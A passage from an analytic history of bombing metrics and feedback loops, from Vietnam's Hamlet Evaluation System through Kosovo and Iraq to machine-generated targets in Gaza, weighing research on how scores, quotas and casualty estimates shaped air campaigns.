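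Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, defended the count itself. He found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed in Laos. He did not think this proved the claims, but he considered them a reasonable basis for discussion. By the CIA's figures, however, North Vietnam's stock of trucks roughly doubled. This weakens the comparison, because many of the imported trucks cannot have been replacements for destroyed ones.

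Another defence of the bombing is that it was meant to protect the American withdrawal, and North Vietnam did not launch a full invasion until March 1972, after most American soldiers had gone home. Tilford replies that ground forces had to make large attacks on enemy troops or supply areas in 1969, 1970 and 1971 to prevent an offensive, so those forces may deserve much of the credit. The 1972 invasion included tanks and heavy artillery, which suggests that enough supplies had got through.

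Nalty concludes that Commando Hunt only inconvenienced the enemy. He attributes this to the jungle, the resilience of the North Vietnamese, the limits of the technology and a lack of information about the trail. Tilford, who prepared intelligence briefings at a headquarters in Thailand in 1970 and 1971, puts more of the blame on the Air Force. He describes how daily slides of trucks destroyed and damaged took the place of a strategy. In his view, the Air Force succeeded only in "fooling itself" into believing the campaign worked.

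Tilford's argument helps explain why the campaign lasted so long, but it does not show that the truck count made the campaign grow. The United States was leaving the war and had no clear standard of success, and with a high count, commanders had little reason to question their methods. The invasion of 1972 stopped Commando Hunt because the Air Force needed the aircraft in South Vietnam.

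## A score that responds to the bombing: the Hamlet Evaluation System in South Vietnam

By 1970 American officials were grading the security of more than 10,000 hamlets in South Vietnam, and air planners considered the grades when deciding where to bomb. The grade is a responsive score, meaning that acting on it can change its inputs. A raid might weaken the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, and so improve a hamlet's next grade. It might instead drive villagers to join them, which would worsen the grade and make another raid more likely.

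In Laos, analysts had one running count of trucks and little to compare it with. In South Vietnam, the Hamlet Evaluation System graded thousands of hamlets at once, and some received a worse grade than nearly identical ones only because of how a computer rounded its results. Economists have used those cases to measure the feedback loop between the grades and the bombing.

### From advisers' opinions to an algorithm

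The Hamlet Evaluation System began in 1967. American district advisers gave each hamlet a letter from A to E, based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the letters did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so the United States hired a defence consulting firm to design a more objective measure. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, the economists Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstructed how the new version worked and could reproduce every grade. They used computer tapes, which probably survived only because lawyers subpoenaed them in a lawsuit involving IBM, and uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army base in Washington.

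From July 1969 the advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy, some every month and others every quarter. They worked with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. David Donovan, a former officer, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers passed the job to subordinates or rushed it. Nobody collected answers for hamlets under Viet Cong control, which made up about 3% of the monthly records.

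Clerks entered the answers into IBM 360 mainframes, the same family of computers that processed the signals of Igloo White, the sensor network in Laos. The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel it did the following:

1. It gave the hamlet an equal chance, 20%, of belonging to each of five security classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Statisticians call this a flat prior.
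2. It took the answers one by one and revised the five chances by Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence.
3. It counted an A as 5 points, a B as 4, and so on down to 1 for an E, and calculated the expected number of points.
4. It rounded the result to the nearest whole number.

The program then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet.

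### One update, worked through

Bayes's rule requires the probability of each answer in each kind of hamlet. Suppose a submodel has only two questions. The adviser's answers are that nobody saw armed Viet Cong in the hamlet that month and that the hamlet chief sleeps there only some nights. The questions and figures in this example are invented.

| Class | Points | Starting chance | Likelihood of first answer | Chance after it | Likelihood of second answer | Chance after both |
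|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| D | 2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| E | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

For class A, the program multiplies 0.20 by 0.8 and gets 0.16. The same step gives 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 for the other classes, and the five products add up to 0.40. Dividing each product by that total makes the chances add up to 1 again, so class A now has a chance of 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 0.40. The second answer works in the same way, starting from the new chances. The expected score is then

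(5 × 0.17) + (4 × 0.39) + (3 × 0.26) + (2 × 0.13) + (1 × 0.04) ≈ 3.52

with the unrounded chances, and the program rounds it to 4, a B.

The result depends heavily on the likelihoods. If the second answer had a likelihood of 0.3 in an E hamlet instead of 0.2, the expected score would be 3.47 and the hamlet would get a C, although nothing in it had changed.

For at least one submodel, the designers got these likelihoods by surveying military officers in the field, who were told that they had been chosen "to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' answers varied widely. The designers threw out any that lay more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. The same question could also have different likelihoods in different submodels. Large changes in a hamlet's score followed large changes in its security, according to Dell and Querubin, but the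 exact cutoff between two grades was close to arbitrary.

Rounding made small differences matter more. To combine two submodels, the program rounded each score to the nearest whole number, averaged the results, and rounded the average down. In Dell and Querubin's simplified example, a hamlet that scores 4.7 on one submodel and 4.49 on the other gets a B, because the scores round to 5 and 4. If the second score is 4.5 instead, both round to 5 and the hamlet gets an A. A hamlet with a higher average score could also get a lower grade than another. By the same rule, scores of 5 and 4.49 give a B, while 4.5 and 4.5 give an A.

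When the program combined three scores, the third counted less. In the tables that Dell and Querubin reproduce, two As and a C make an A, and two Es make an E no matter how good the third score is.

### Comparing hamlets on either side of a line

Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be alike in everything except the grade, so any later difference between them should come from the grade and what planners did with it. A simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would be a poor measure of bombing's effects, because planners tended to bomb places where the Viet Cong were already strong.

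Advisers could hardly have cheated to move a hamlet across a line, because the likelihoods were classified, the unrounded scores were kept only in the computer's memory, and planners saw only the final grade. The two groups also looked similar before the grade came out, including in how often the Viet Cong had attacked troops nearby since 1964.

The economists first found that the grade affected the bombing. They measured strikes by the share of months in which American or South Vietnamese air or artillery fire hit in or near a populated part of the village. In the next quarter this share averaged 28%, and it was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above.

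In a 1969 trial of the system, computers calculated the grades but nobody sent them to the planners. If hamlets just below a line had attracted bombs for some reason other than their grade, they should have attracted them in 1969 too. But the share of months with strikes was 1.6 percentage points lower for these hamlets than for those just above the line, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The trial sample is smaller, but its margin of error runs from about −5 to +2 points, which excludes an effect as large as the later one.

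The effect varied a good deal from one threshold to another.

| Threshold | Share of hamlets studied | Monthly chance of a strike just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 35% | about 5% | about 10% |
| B to C | 46% | about 25% | about 30% |
| C to D | 16% | about 50% | about 50% |
| D to E | 3% | about 55% | nearly 75% |

The chance of a strike was about 70 percentage points higher for the least safe of these hamlets than for the safest. The jumps at the thresholds between grades account for about 30 of those points, and two-thirds of that comes from the threshold between D and E, where there were few hamlets. The other 40 points come from differences within grades, where planners saw the same letter for every hamlet and presumably relied on other information, such as reports of enemy movements.

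Air planners seem to have been the only people who used the grade this way. Dell and Querubin found no sign that the grade affected ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or development teams in the next quarter. They therefore attribute the extra strikes mainly to aircraft, although their measure does not separate bombs from shells.

### What happened to the bombed hamlets

The bombing made security worse. The table gives the estimated effect of raising a hamlet from no strikes to the average level, which was a strike in 26% of the months between its first grade near a threshold and the American withdrawal. The ranges are 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

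| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Viet Cong base nearby | 22% | +30 | +8 to +51 |
| Attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |

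The guerrilla squads matter most for the argument because their members were part-time fighters from the village itself, so more squads suggest that more villagers had joined the Viet Cong. Full-time units could have come from elsewhere, in which case bombing would only have moved existing fighters around. The rise in attacks is less certain because its estimated range includes zero.

These estimates are large partly because the economists extrapolated from a small difference in bombing. Being just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by 4.4 points over the rest of the war, and it raised the chance of a guerrilla squad by roughly the same amount. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect per unit of bombing, and multiplying by 26 gives the 27 points in the table. This assumes that the effect stays proportional to the bombing up to about six times the difference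 the economists observed. The assumption cannot hold for the country as a whole, because average bombing would then account for more Viet Cong bases than existed. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

Another weakness is that one questionnaire supplied the grade, the record of strikes and most of the outcomes. An adviser might have reported more Viet Cong activity in a bombed hamlet to justify the bombing, or less to show that it was working. Dell and Querubin therefore looked at separate military records. Over time, American units operated and attacked more often near heavily bombed hamlets, which would be expected if security there was getting worse. In surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a threshold perceived more Viet Cong terrorism and rated the police and local officials as less effective. The surveys covered only a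 small number of hamlets, but their results are consistent with the military records.

### The next quarter's grade

Dell and Querubin present evidence for all three links of a feedback loop. A grade just below a threshold led to more strikes in the following quarter. An average amount of bombing in that quarter lowered a hamlet's chance of being in the more secure of two groups by 19 percentage points. The advisers' answers about security then went into the next grade, and the economists conclude that the worse grade made further bombing more likely.

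They point to how long the effect lasted. A single unlucky rounding raised the share of months with strikes by 5.4 percentage points in the first quarter and by an average of 4.4 points over the period until American withdrawal. Without feedback, the difference might have faded sooner.

A lasting difference alone would not prove that the first strikes contributed to it. If a hamlet's answers stayed the same, the program would produce the same grade again and planners would have the same reason to bomb, whether or not the first strikes had any effect. This may explain some of the difference. The measured fall in security is stronger evidence that the strikes contributed.

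The published figures allow a rough guess at the loop's gain (further strikes per strike). A drop of one grade raises the share of months with strikes by about 5 points, or 0.16 of a month per quarter. If strikes in all three months of a quarter lowered a hamlet's grade by exactly one, they would lead to 0.16 of a month of strikes in the next quarter, a gain of about 0.05. If the hamlet kept the lower grade for ten quarters, the gain would be about 0.5. The one-grade drop and the ten quarters are both guesses, and the rise in the share between D and E was about four times as large. But on these figures the loop would add to the bombing of most hamlets for a while and then die out.

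Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between two military regions. The Marines commanded the northern region, where they put small units into villages and built schools and clinics, while the Army relied more on heavy firepower. Hamlets on the Marines' side suffered far fewer Viet Cong attacks. Because security counted toward the grade, bombing could have widened an existing gap between the two sides. They estimate that strikes were 11 points less common on the Marines' side, but the standard error is 10 points, so the true difference may be zero. The two sides also differed about as much in 1969, before planners had the grades, so the loop between grades and bombing cannot have created the gap.

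### Why bombing could strengthen the Viet Cong

American leaders had expected the opposite. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Lyndon Johnson that reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare. American aircraft dropped leaflets on the countryside to warn villagers, including one that said their village "will be bombed again if you harbor the Viet Cong in any way". If villagers could have obeyed, the loop might have been a balancing one, in which strikes drove out the insurgents, the grade improved and the bombing stopped.

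But unarmed villagers could not easily evict armed men. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) explains the problem as one of incentives. If a government punishes only people it suspects of helping the rebels, a villager can stay safe by refusing to help. A bomb on a village is about as likely to kill someone who refused as someone who did not, so refusing offers no protection. Refusing may even be more dangerous, because insurgents are harder to find and can protect the people who join them.

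The bombing's inaccuracy made this worse. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common American fighter-bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target, so pilots could hit a village but not single out the insurgents in it. In RAND interviews with captured and defecting Viet Cong, volunteers reported grievances against the government more often than men the Viet Cong had forced to serve, which is consistent with anger leading some people to join. Lost income could also have pushed people to join, but Dell and Querubin found that bombing affected the economy less, and more slowly, than it affected security.

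When firepower did not end the war as quickly as military leaders had hoped, they argued that it was effective but that they had not used enough of it. J. D. Bernal attributed similar reasoning to Lord Cherwell after the survey of Birmingham. Someone who reasons this way will see a worse grade as a reason for more bombing and is unlikely to ask whether the bombing caused it.

### An earlier study of Vietnam and a contrary result from Chechnya

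Kocher and colleagues had already found that bombing shifted control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong. They followed more than 10,000 hamlets for six months, looking at bombing in September 1969 and at who controlled the hamlets in the months after. They used the Hamlet Evaluation System's five-point scale, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Study* (2011).

Dell and Querubin reach the same conclusion but object to part of the method. To separate the effect of bombing from its causes, Kocher and colleagues used Viet Cong strength in July and August to predict which hamlets would be bombed in September. This works only if earlier strength affects later strength solely through bombing. That assumption is hard to believe, because a hamlet with many insurgents in August would probably have many in October even without bombing. Kocher and colleagues also used other methods, including matching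 similar hamlets, and got consistent results.

The earlier study also raises the possibility that the loop did not need the tool. In September 1969 the new grades were still being piloted and planners did not have them, but aircraft were already bombing places where the Viet Cong were strong. In Newswise's *Aerial Bombing Can Swell the Ranks of Insurgents*, Pepinsky describes the research as a way to chart the "co-evolution of bombing and insurgent control". If bombing followed the insurgents and also strengthened them, patrol reports and officers' judgement could have been enough to sustain a loop. The revised grade would then have strengthened an existing loop, and the jumps at the thresholds measure only what the grade added.

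In a 2009 article that both Vietnam studies discuss, the political scientist Jason Lyall found the opposite effect in Chechnya, where Russian artillery shelled villages. He compared changes in shelled villages with changes in similar villages that were not shelled, and found that insurgent attacks fell substantially in the shelled ones. He argued that the shelling was close to random because the soldiers fired at random intervals and were often drunk. A score based on attacks would have improved after such shelling, so a planner who followed it would have fired less.

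Kocher and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. First, the Chechen insurgency was local and decentralised, so villagers may have been able to pressure the fighters among them, while the Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and help from outside the village. Second, Lyall counted attacks, whereas Kocher and colleagues measured control. Attacks can be rare wherever either side is firmly in charge, since insurgents who already run a village have no need to attack it.

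Dell and Querubin did look at attacks and found an increase, though an uncertain one, which somewhat weakens the second explanation. The first explanation may be right, but two wars are too few to test it. Other research they cite links civilian casualties to later insurgent violence in Afghanistan but not in Iraq. Whether a security score and a bombing campaign reinforce each other may therefore depend on the insurgency, and a planner could not assume in advance that bombing would improve security or worsen it.

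### Whether the loop added strikes or moved them

Dell and Querubin's comparison shows which hamlets received more strikes, but it cannot show whether total bombing rose. If the grades had led commanders to double the bombing everywhere, hamlets on both sides of a threshold would have been bombed more, and the comparison would not have revealed the increase.

The way the Americans allocated aircraft suggests that the score mostly affected where they bombed rather than how much. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to immediate intelligence. The commander of each military region planned most of them in advance and had a quota of sorties to assign. Under a fixed quota, as in the urn model of policing, sending an extra sortie to one hamlet means sending one fewer somewhere else. The economists found no significant effect of a hamlet's grade on the bombing of villages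 within 10 kilometres, so any diverted strikes probably came from farther away in the region.

The trend over time also suggests that the grades did not have a large effect on the total amount of bombing. Strikes hit near the hamlets studied in 39% of months in the 1969 sample and 28% of months in the 1970 to 1972 sample, although the average grade tended to get worse over those years. If grades had controlled the total, strikes should have become more frequent. The American withdrawal is the most likely reason they did not, and without the grades strikes might have become even less frequent. The two samples contain slightly different hamlets, and the measure counts months with strikes rather than tons of bombs, so heavier raids could have offset some of the decline.

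Planners also considered other things besides the grade. Dell and Querubin, citing a 1969 Air Force history, list the region's military goals, the safety of friendly troops, the position of ground units and the movements of the enemy. In a summary for general readers, they write that the United States used hamlets' scores "to decide which ones to bomb", which is stronger than the evidence in their paper. Their estimates apply to hamlets that were near a threshold and that planners would have spared if the grade had been slightly better. Planners would have bombed an important target whatever its grade if they had detailed intelligence about it.

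Growth in the bombing may have given simple grades more influence. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning a sortie. As the air war grew, the Air Force cut this procedure back so that they could assign large numbers of sorties. Planners then knew less about each place they bombed, so a single letter summarising 169 answers would have been more useful to them. The Air Force cut the procedure back before the revised grades existed, so the grades cannot have caused that change.

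## Quotas and casualty limits: Kosovo and Iraq

In Vietnam each regional commander had a quota of sorties to assign, which limited the bombing. During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999, General Wesley Clark, the alliance's military commander, demanded 2,000 targets. A quota of targets increases the bombing, because staffs must keep finding places to bomb until they reach the number.

A casualty limit is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs higher approval. It should restrain a campaign driven by a quota, but it also sets how much harm planners may cause without that approval, and a low casualty estimate can make a strike easier to approve.

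### A demand for 2,000 targets

NATO began bombing in March 1999 to stop Serbian abuses in Kosovo. Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, held out for 78 days, much longer than expected. Smith reports in *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* that the target list grew from 250 in the original plan to 976, or about nine new targets a day. The final total was still less than half of Clark's number.

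Nobody had made a coherent study of the Serbian military's weak points before the war, so staffs had little basis for choosing the new targets. By day 41 the air operations centre said it lacked defined policy objectives, and its staff were inferring them from President Bill Clinton's public statements. *Kill Chain* argues that Clark's demand made it easy to justify any target by its connection to Milošević's government. Smith, however, writes that staffs struggled at the approval stage to show that strikes were militarily necessary, and that NATO was slow to agree. Both accounts could be right if a weak connection to the government was enough to nominate a target but not to get it approved.

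Smith writes that the allies also passed over many targets because they overestimated the risk to civilians. Some analysts blame an unproven estimation method, and others American fears of losing support at home or among the allies.

Because damage assessment was poor, crews attacked some targets again when they did not need to. Even a target they had hit could be struck again if confirmation came late. The campaign used nearly 8,500 guided weapons, and another 30 days at that rate might have used up the American stock.

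The target list nearly quadrupled, which is escalation in the sense of widening what forces may strike. It is unclear how much of this the quota caused. NATO would have looked for more targets anyway because Milošević refused to give way, and his refusal probably explains why Clark wanted so many.

### How the Chinese embassy passed every check

In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Yugoslav capital, and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, 440 metres away. According to Warrior Maven, a military news site, American officials believed the directorate helped supply missile parts to Libya and Iraq. The directorate was the only target the CIA nominated during the war.

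Jon Lindsay, who served as a Navy intelligence officer during the campaign, examines the error in his book *Information Technology and Military Power*, and *Kill Chain* retells his account. Analysts had the directorate's street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a position from three outdated maps. The embassy had recently moved to the spot they chose. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's facilities database did not include it, so checking the target against the database could not reveal the mistake.

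Each later review relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this circular reporting, when a growing pile of documents "created the illusion of multiple validations" while repeating a single error. Suppose a reviewer misses a wrong location one time in five. If three reviewers check the original evidence independently, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the second and third read only the first reviewer's paperwork, all three will miss it about 20% of the time. The nuclear planners' formula had the same weakness.

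An intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts on the night of the strike. Someone asked him specifically about collateral damage, the military term for harm to civilians and their property. He could not put a concern into words, and the strike went ahead. Asking about collateral damage took for granted that the building was the right one, and a casualty estimate does not protect against a mistake about what the target is.

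By then the CIA's nomination was a PowerPoint slide that looked as well vetted as hundreds of others. Clark's demand may help explain why the agency proposed a target at all, and it gave reviewers many more slides to check. But old maps and a missing database entry could have led to the same error in a campaign with 50 targets.

### Estimating civilian deaths in Iraq

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American planners used a computer model to compare ways of attacking each target. According to Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War*, the model helped them find the weapon, fuze, angle of attack and time of day that would have the desired effect with the fewest civilian casualties. Broadly, a casualty estimate of this kind combines the reach of the weapon's blast and fragments, the protection nearby buildings give, and the number of people likely to be inside them.

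In this invented example, the target is a headquarters beside an office block that holds 90 people by day and five at night. A large bomb would give each person in the block a 40% chance of dying, and a smaller one a 10% chance. The large bomb would therefore be expected to kill 36 people in the block by day or two at night, and the smaller one nine by day or 0.5 at night.

| | By day | At night |
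|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 36 | 2 |
| Smaller bomb | 9 | 0.5 |

Striking at night lowers the casualty estimate more here than using a smaller bomb does. But the estimate then depends on knowing who is in the building at night. If 50 people have moved into the basement for safety, the large bomb would kill about 20 of them.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to approve any strike estimated to cause more than 30 civilian casualties, a term that can include the wounded. (Journalists later reported similar limits for Israeli strikes in Gaza.) A senior officer at Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, told Human Rights Watch that the review began with over 11,000 aim points. Planners dropped many and changed how they would attack many others. That left 24 to 28 targets with high estimates. Officials briefed these up the chain of command to President George W.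 Bush, and the air forces hit 20 of them.

The estimates therefore had most of their effect before anything reached Rumsfeld or Bush. Between 71% and 83% of the targets that remained on the high list were bombed. The approval rate could have been higher, since commanders may have had permission to bomb some of the others and never needed to use it.

Human Rights Watch spent a month investigating in Iraq and concluded that the process had mostly worked well for targets planned in advance. It found that the main failures involved targets that appeared during the fighting, above all Iraqi leaders.

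### Fifty strikes on Iraq's leaders

The United States launched 50 air strikes against Iraqi leaders during the invasion and killed none of the leaders it targeted. Human Rights Watch (2006) later put the number of strikes at more than 50. Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, had recommended the strikes. According to *Kill Chain*, he left two weeks after the invasion to join Human Rights Watch, and in Iraq he stood in a crater left by one of the strikes.

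Much of the intelligence came from intercepted satellite phones. A phone's reported position was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the phone could be anywhere in a circle of about 31,400 square metres. The bombs dropped on the al-Mansur district of Baghdad had a published accuracy of 13 metres, so they could land close to where the crew aimed and still hit the wrong house.

Central Command also had little time to estimate casualties. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, by the Air Force's Stutz (2003), describes a team that estimated the danger to civilians before each strike and then looked for a weapon that would reduce it. But at al-Mansur, four 2,000-pound bombs exploded only 45 minutes after a report that Saddam Hussein might have entered a building. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that the casualty estimate for that strike was inadequate.

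Human Rights Watch investigated four of the leadership strikes on the ground.

| Place | Intended target | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Dura, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | 1 |
| Al-Tuwaisi, Basra | Ali Hassan al-Majid, commander in the south | 17 |
| Al-Mansur, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein | about 18 |
| Al-Karrada, Baghdad | Saddam Hussein's half-brother Watban | 6 |

In Basra, thirteen members of one family had gathered in a reinforced room next to the targeted house, and ten of them died.

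The four strikes killed 42 civilians in total, but none killed more than 18, so even a perfect forecast of the deaths would have stayed under the limit of 30. Counting the wounded might have put some of the strikes over it. Because the limit applied to each strike and not to the total, commanders who stayed under it every time could still kill hundreds of civilians in 50 strikes.

Commanders continued the strikes even though they kept failing. Human Rights Watch says they continued partly because of problems with damage assessment, which a senior official at Central Command called "broken" because it could not keep up with the fighting. After the al-Mansur strike, the Pentagon's spokesman could report that there was a hole in the ground but could not say who had been there. One intelligence official explained that nobody knew whether Saddam Hussein had survived the first attack, so the US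 tried to kill him again in case he had.

The strikes targeted at least 13 leaders, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that relayed a *New York Times* investigation. If there were exactly 13, at least 37 of the 50 strikes were further attempts on leaders the Americans had already attacked. A lack of balancing feedback explains this repetition better than a reinforcing loop does, because a new phone intercept would probably have led to a strike whether or not an earlier one had taken place. Prompt news of the failures might have led commanders to suspend the strikes. By mid-November, 40 of the 55 most-wanted Iraqis had died or been taken into custody anyway, all since the declared end of major combat.

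### Slower shifts under British officers

Some officers in the air operations centre slowed the process down. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who had worked there during the invasion, studied how it handled targets that might soon move or disappear. Smith reports that a cell of 25 people developed over 3,000 such targets in three weeks and assigned more than 2,000 for attack, or nearly 100 a day.

Royal Air Force officers held key leadership posts on some shifts. According to *Kill Chain*'s summary of what Fyfe saw, American leaders pressed ahead, while British leaders went back over the risks and benefits before approving a strike. He credited the British with "a very positive dampening effect". Their shifts were slower but had no friendly fire or significant collateral damage.

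*Kill Chain* concludes that the delay caught mistakes. Fyfe's observation that British officers often kept an operation from moving too soon supports this, because it describes the delay in practice. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) reported that it had delegated decisions on such targets to commanders in the region, so the British had authority to move fast when they wanted to, and the slower pace need not have come from waiting for London.

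The comparison cannot prove that working more slowly made each strike safer. Friendly fire and serious collateral damage are uncommon, so a shift may avoid them by luck. If one strike in a hundred goes badly wrong, a shift that approves 50 strikes has about a 60% chance that none will (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Nobody assigned strikes to shifts at random, so the British-led shifts may have had easier targets. British officers also worked under tighter rules of engagement, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from that of the pace or the officers' temperament.

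A slower shift may also strike less often. This would reduce the harm to civilians without making any single strike safer, and it might let some real targets escape. A fair test would need the number of strikes each shift approved and turned down, with the type of target and the result.

### Whether estimates restrain bombing or license it

Sarah Sewall, a former Pentagon official, makes the case that casualty estimates restrain bombing in *Chasing Success* (2016), a book that the Air Force's research institute encouraged. She argues that the Air Force has led the American military in reducing civilian harm since the 1990s, and that its new tactics and technology saved countless lives. She writes that modern American-led air campaigns cause surprisingly few civilian casualties compared with earlier wars.

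Human Rights Watch often criticizes those campaigns, and its findings partly match hers. Guided weapons rose from 8% of the bombs in the 1991 Gulf War to nearly two-thirds in 2003. Planners in 2003 also chose to bomb at night, when fewer civilians were on the streets, and used delayed fuzes to contain the blast.

But Sewall's account of the Air Force's motives supports the other side. In the 1990s, political and military leaders restricted air operations after bombs killed civilians. The Air Force set out to prevent such incidents because it wanted airpower to remain a tool of choice and wanted as much freedom to operate as possible. Fewer deaths per strike therefore weakened a balancing loop, because leaders could approve more strikes before the public or the allies objected.

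Both sides can use the same arithmetic. Suppose deaths per strike fall from 2 to 1 while strikes rise from 100 to 300.

| Case | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| After | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Same rise in strikes, no improvement | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Same improvement, no rise in strikes | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Someone who thinks the 300 strikes would have happened anyway will compare 300 deaths with 600 and conclude that the improvement saved 300 lives. Someone who thinks leaders accepted the extra strikes because each did less harm will compare 300 with 200 and conclude that the improvement caused 100 more deaths. The improvement reduced deaths if leaders would have approved more than 150 strikes without it and increased them if leaders would have approved fewer, because 150 strikes at the old rate would also have killed 300 people.

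Bombing campaigns do not easily fit the second reading. Human Rights Watch's figures imply that the Americans and their allies dropped roughly 250,000 bombs in 1991, against 29,199 in 2003, a fall of almost nine-tenths while accuracy improved. But the wars had different aims, and one guided bomb often replaces many unguided ones, so the number of places hit may not have fallen nearly as much.

Sewall also describes an Air Force study from June 2009, written in response to complaints that air strikes were killing too many Afghan civilians. Its analysts matched 25 incidents that Human Rights Watch had recorded between January 2006 and July 2008 with 64 American air strikes. When ground operations increased, so did air strikes and civilian casualties. This suggests that the number of strikes depended on troops' calls for help, regardless of the estimates. But the sample was small, and the analysts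 had no records for special operations forces. They also worked for a service that resented being blamed for strikes that ground commanders had requested.

Total harm in Iraq is no easier to calculate. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq* cites an Associated Press count of 3,240 civilian deaths in the first month, based on about half of the country's hospitals. That count covers more than the air war, so dividing it by the number of air strikes would not give the number of deaths per strike.

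Sewall's claim about harm per strike is well supported. There is also a plausible mechanism by which estimates could make bombing easier to approve, and her own history describes part of it. Neither side can show how many strikes leaders would have refused if the estimates had been worse.

### Raids that supplied the next raid

In the years after the invasion, American special operations forces in Iraq worked in a cycle they called find, fix, finish, exploit and analyse. Finishing a target meant killing or capturing a suspected insurgent. The raiders then exploited what they brought back, such as phones, papers and prisoners' statements, and analysts searched it for the next suspects. These were mostly ground raids, not air strikes, but the procedure contains all three links of a feedback loop.

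Jon Lindsay served with one such unit in Anbar province, western Iraq, in 2007 and 2008. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) counts over 200 raids and over 300 detainees in six months, or about 33 raids and 50 detainees a month. He also cites an estimate that Joint Special Operations Command, which ran the wider campaign, removed as many as 12,000 alleged insurgents between 2003 and 2008 and killed perhaps a third of them. Over five years, that is an average of up to 200 removed a month.

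These averages do not show the gain, meaning the number of leads from each raid that were good enough for another raid. If each raid produced exactly one such lead, the cycle would sustain itself at 33 raids a month. The unit could also have averaged 33 if it had hundreds of leads but only enough teams and helicopters to follow 33 of them a month.

The timing suggests that the raids did not depend on the level of violence. In June 2006 a classified report judged that American and allied forces could no longer defeat the insurgency in Anbar. A year and a half later, violence had fallen to its lowest level of the war, yet Lindsay's unit still concentrated on raids. The military's counterinsurgency manual listed "Focus special forces primarily on raiding" among unsuccessful practices. Lindsay argues that the unit's information systems amplified its Navy commandos' existing preferences. *Kill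 Chain*, drawing on his work, adds that as a target's folder grew thicker, people became less willing to ask whether the man was an insurgent at all, or might even be a potential ally.

Lindsay was the officer responsible for work with local tribes and often argued without success for more of it, so he was not a neutral observer. Many writers credit the wider campaign of raids with crippling the insurgency, in which case stopping when violence fell might have been a mistake. Others credit Anbar's tribes, which had turned against Al-Qaeda in Iraq before the extra American troops arrived. The unit's records could not settle this, because the unit did not measure how its raids affected the province's politics.

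Raids on the wrong people could also have created new insurgents. Lindsay warns that repeated errors cause resentment and prolong a war, and *Disappearing the Dead* makes a similar argument about civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Neither work includes a comparison for Anbar like Dell and Querubin's comparison of South Vietnamese hamlets.

Commanders there did pull back once, in 2006. The task force's snipers were meant to protect American troops, but they tended to attract insurgent attacks, and commanders withdrew them when they realised that the extra fighting was putting those troops in more danger.

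## Machine-generated targets in Gaza

During the Kosovo war, NATO's staffs added about nine targets a day to their list. In Gaza in 2021, a machine produced 100 a day, according to a former head of the Israeli armed forces. Software like this reduces the work of finding and documenting each target so much that the list can grow faster than aircraft can strike the targets on it.

A larger supply of targets leads to more strikes only if an air force is short of them, as Israel's had been. According to RUSI, a British defence research institute, the Israeli air force used to hit every target it knew about within a few weeks of fighting, so in 2019 Israel set up a directorate of several hundred people to build a bank of targets in advance.

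The largest test came after 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Much of what the public knows about the software comes from Israeli officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. The military has confirmed part of their account and denied much of it. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined the tools but could not document when or where the military used them, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

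### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), says the system combines large data sets and suggests which objects an analyst should look at, and that it first used the system in an operation in 2021. On 2 November 2023, the IDF's spokesman said the military used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

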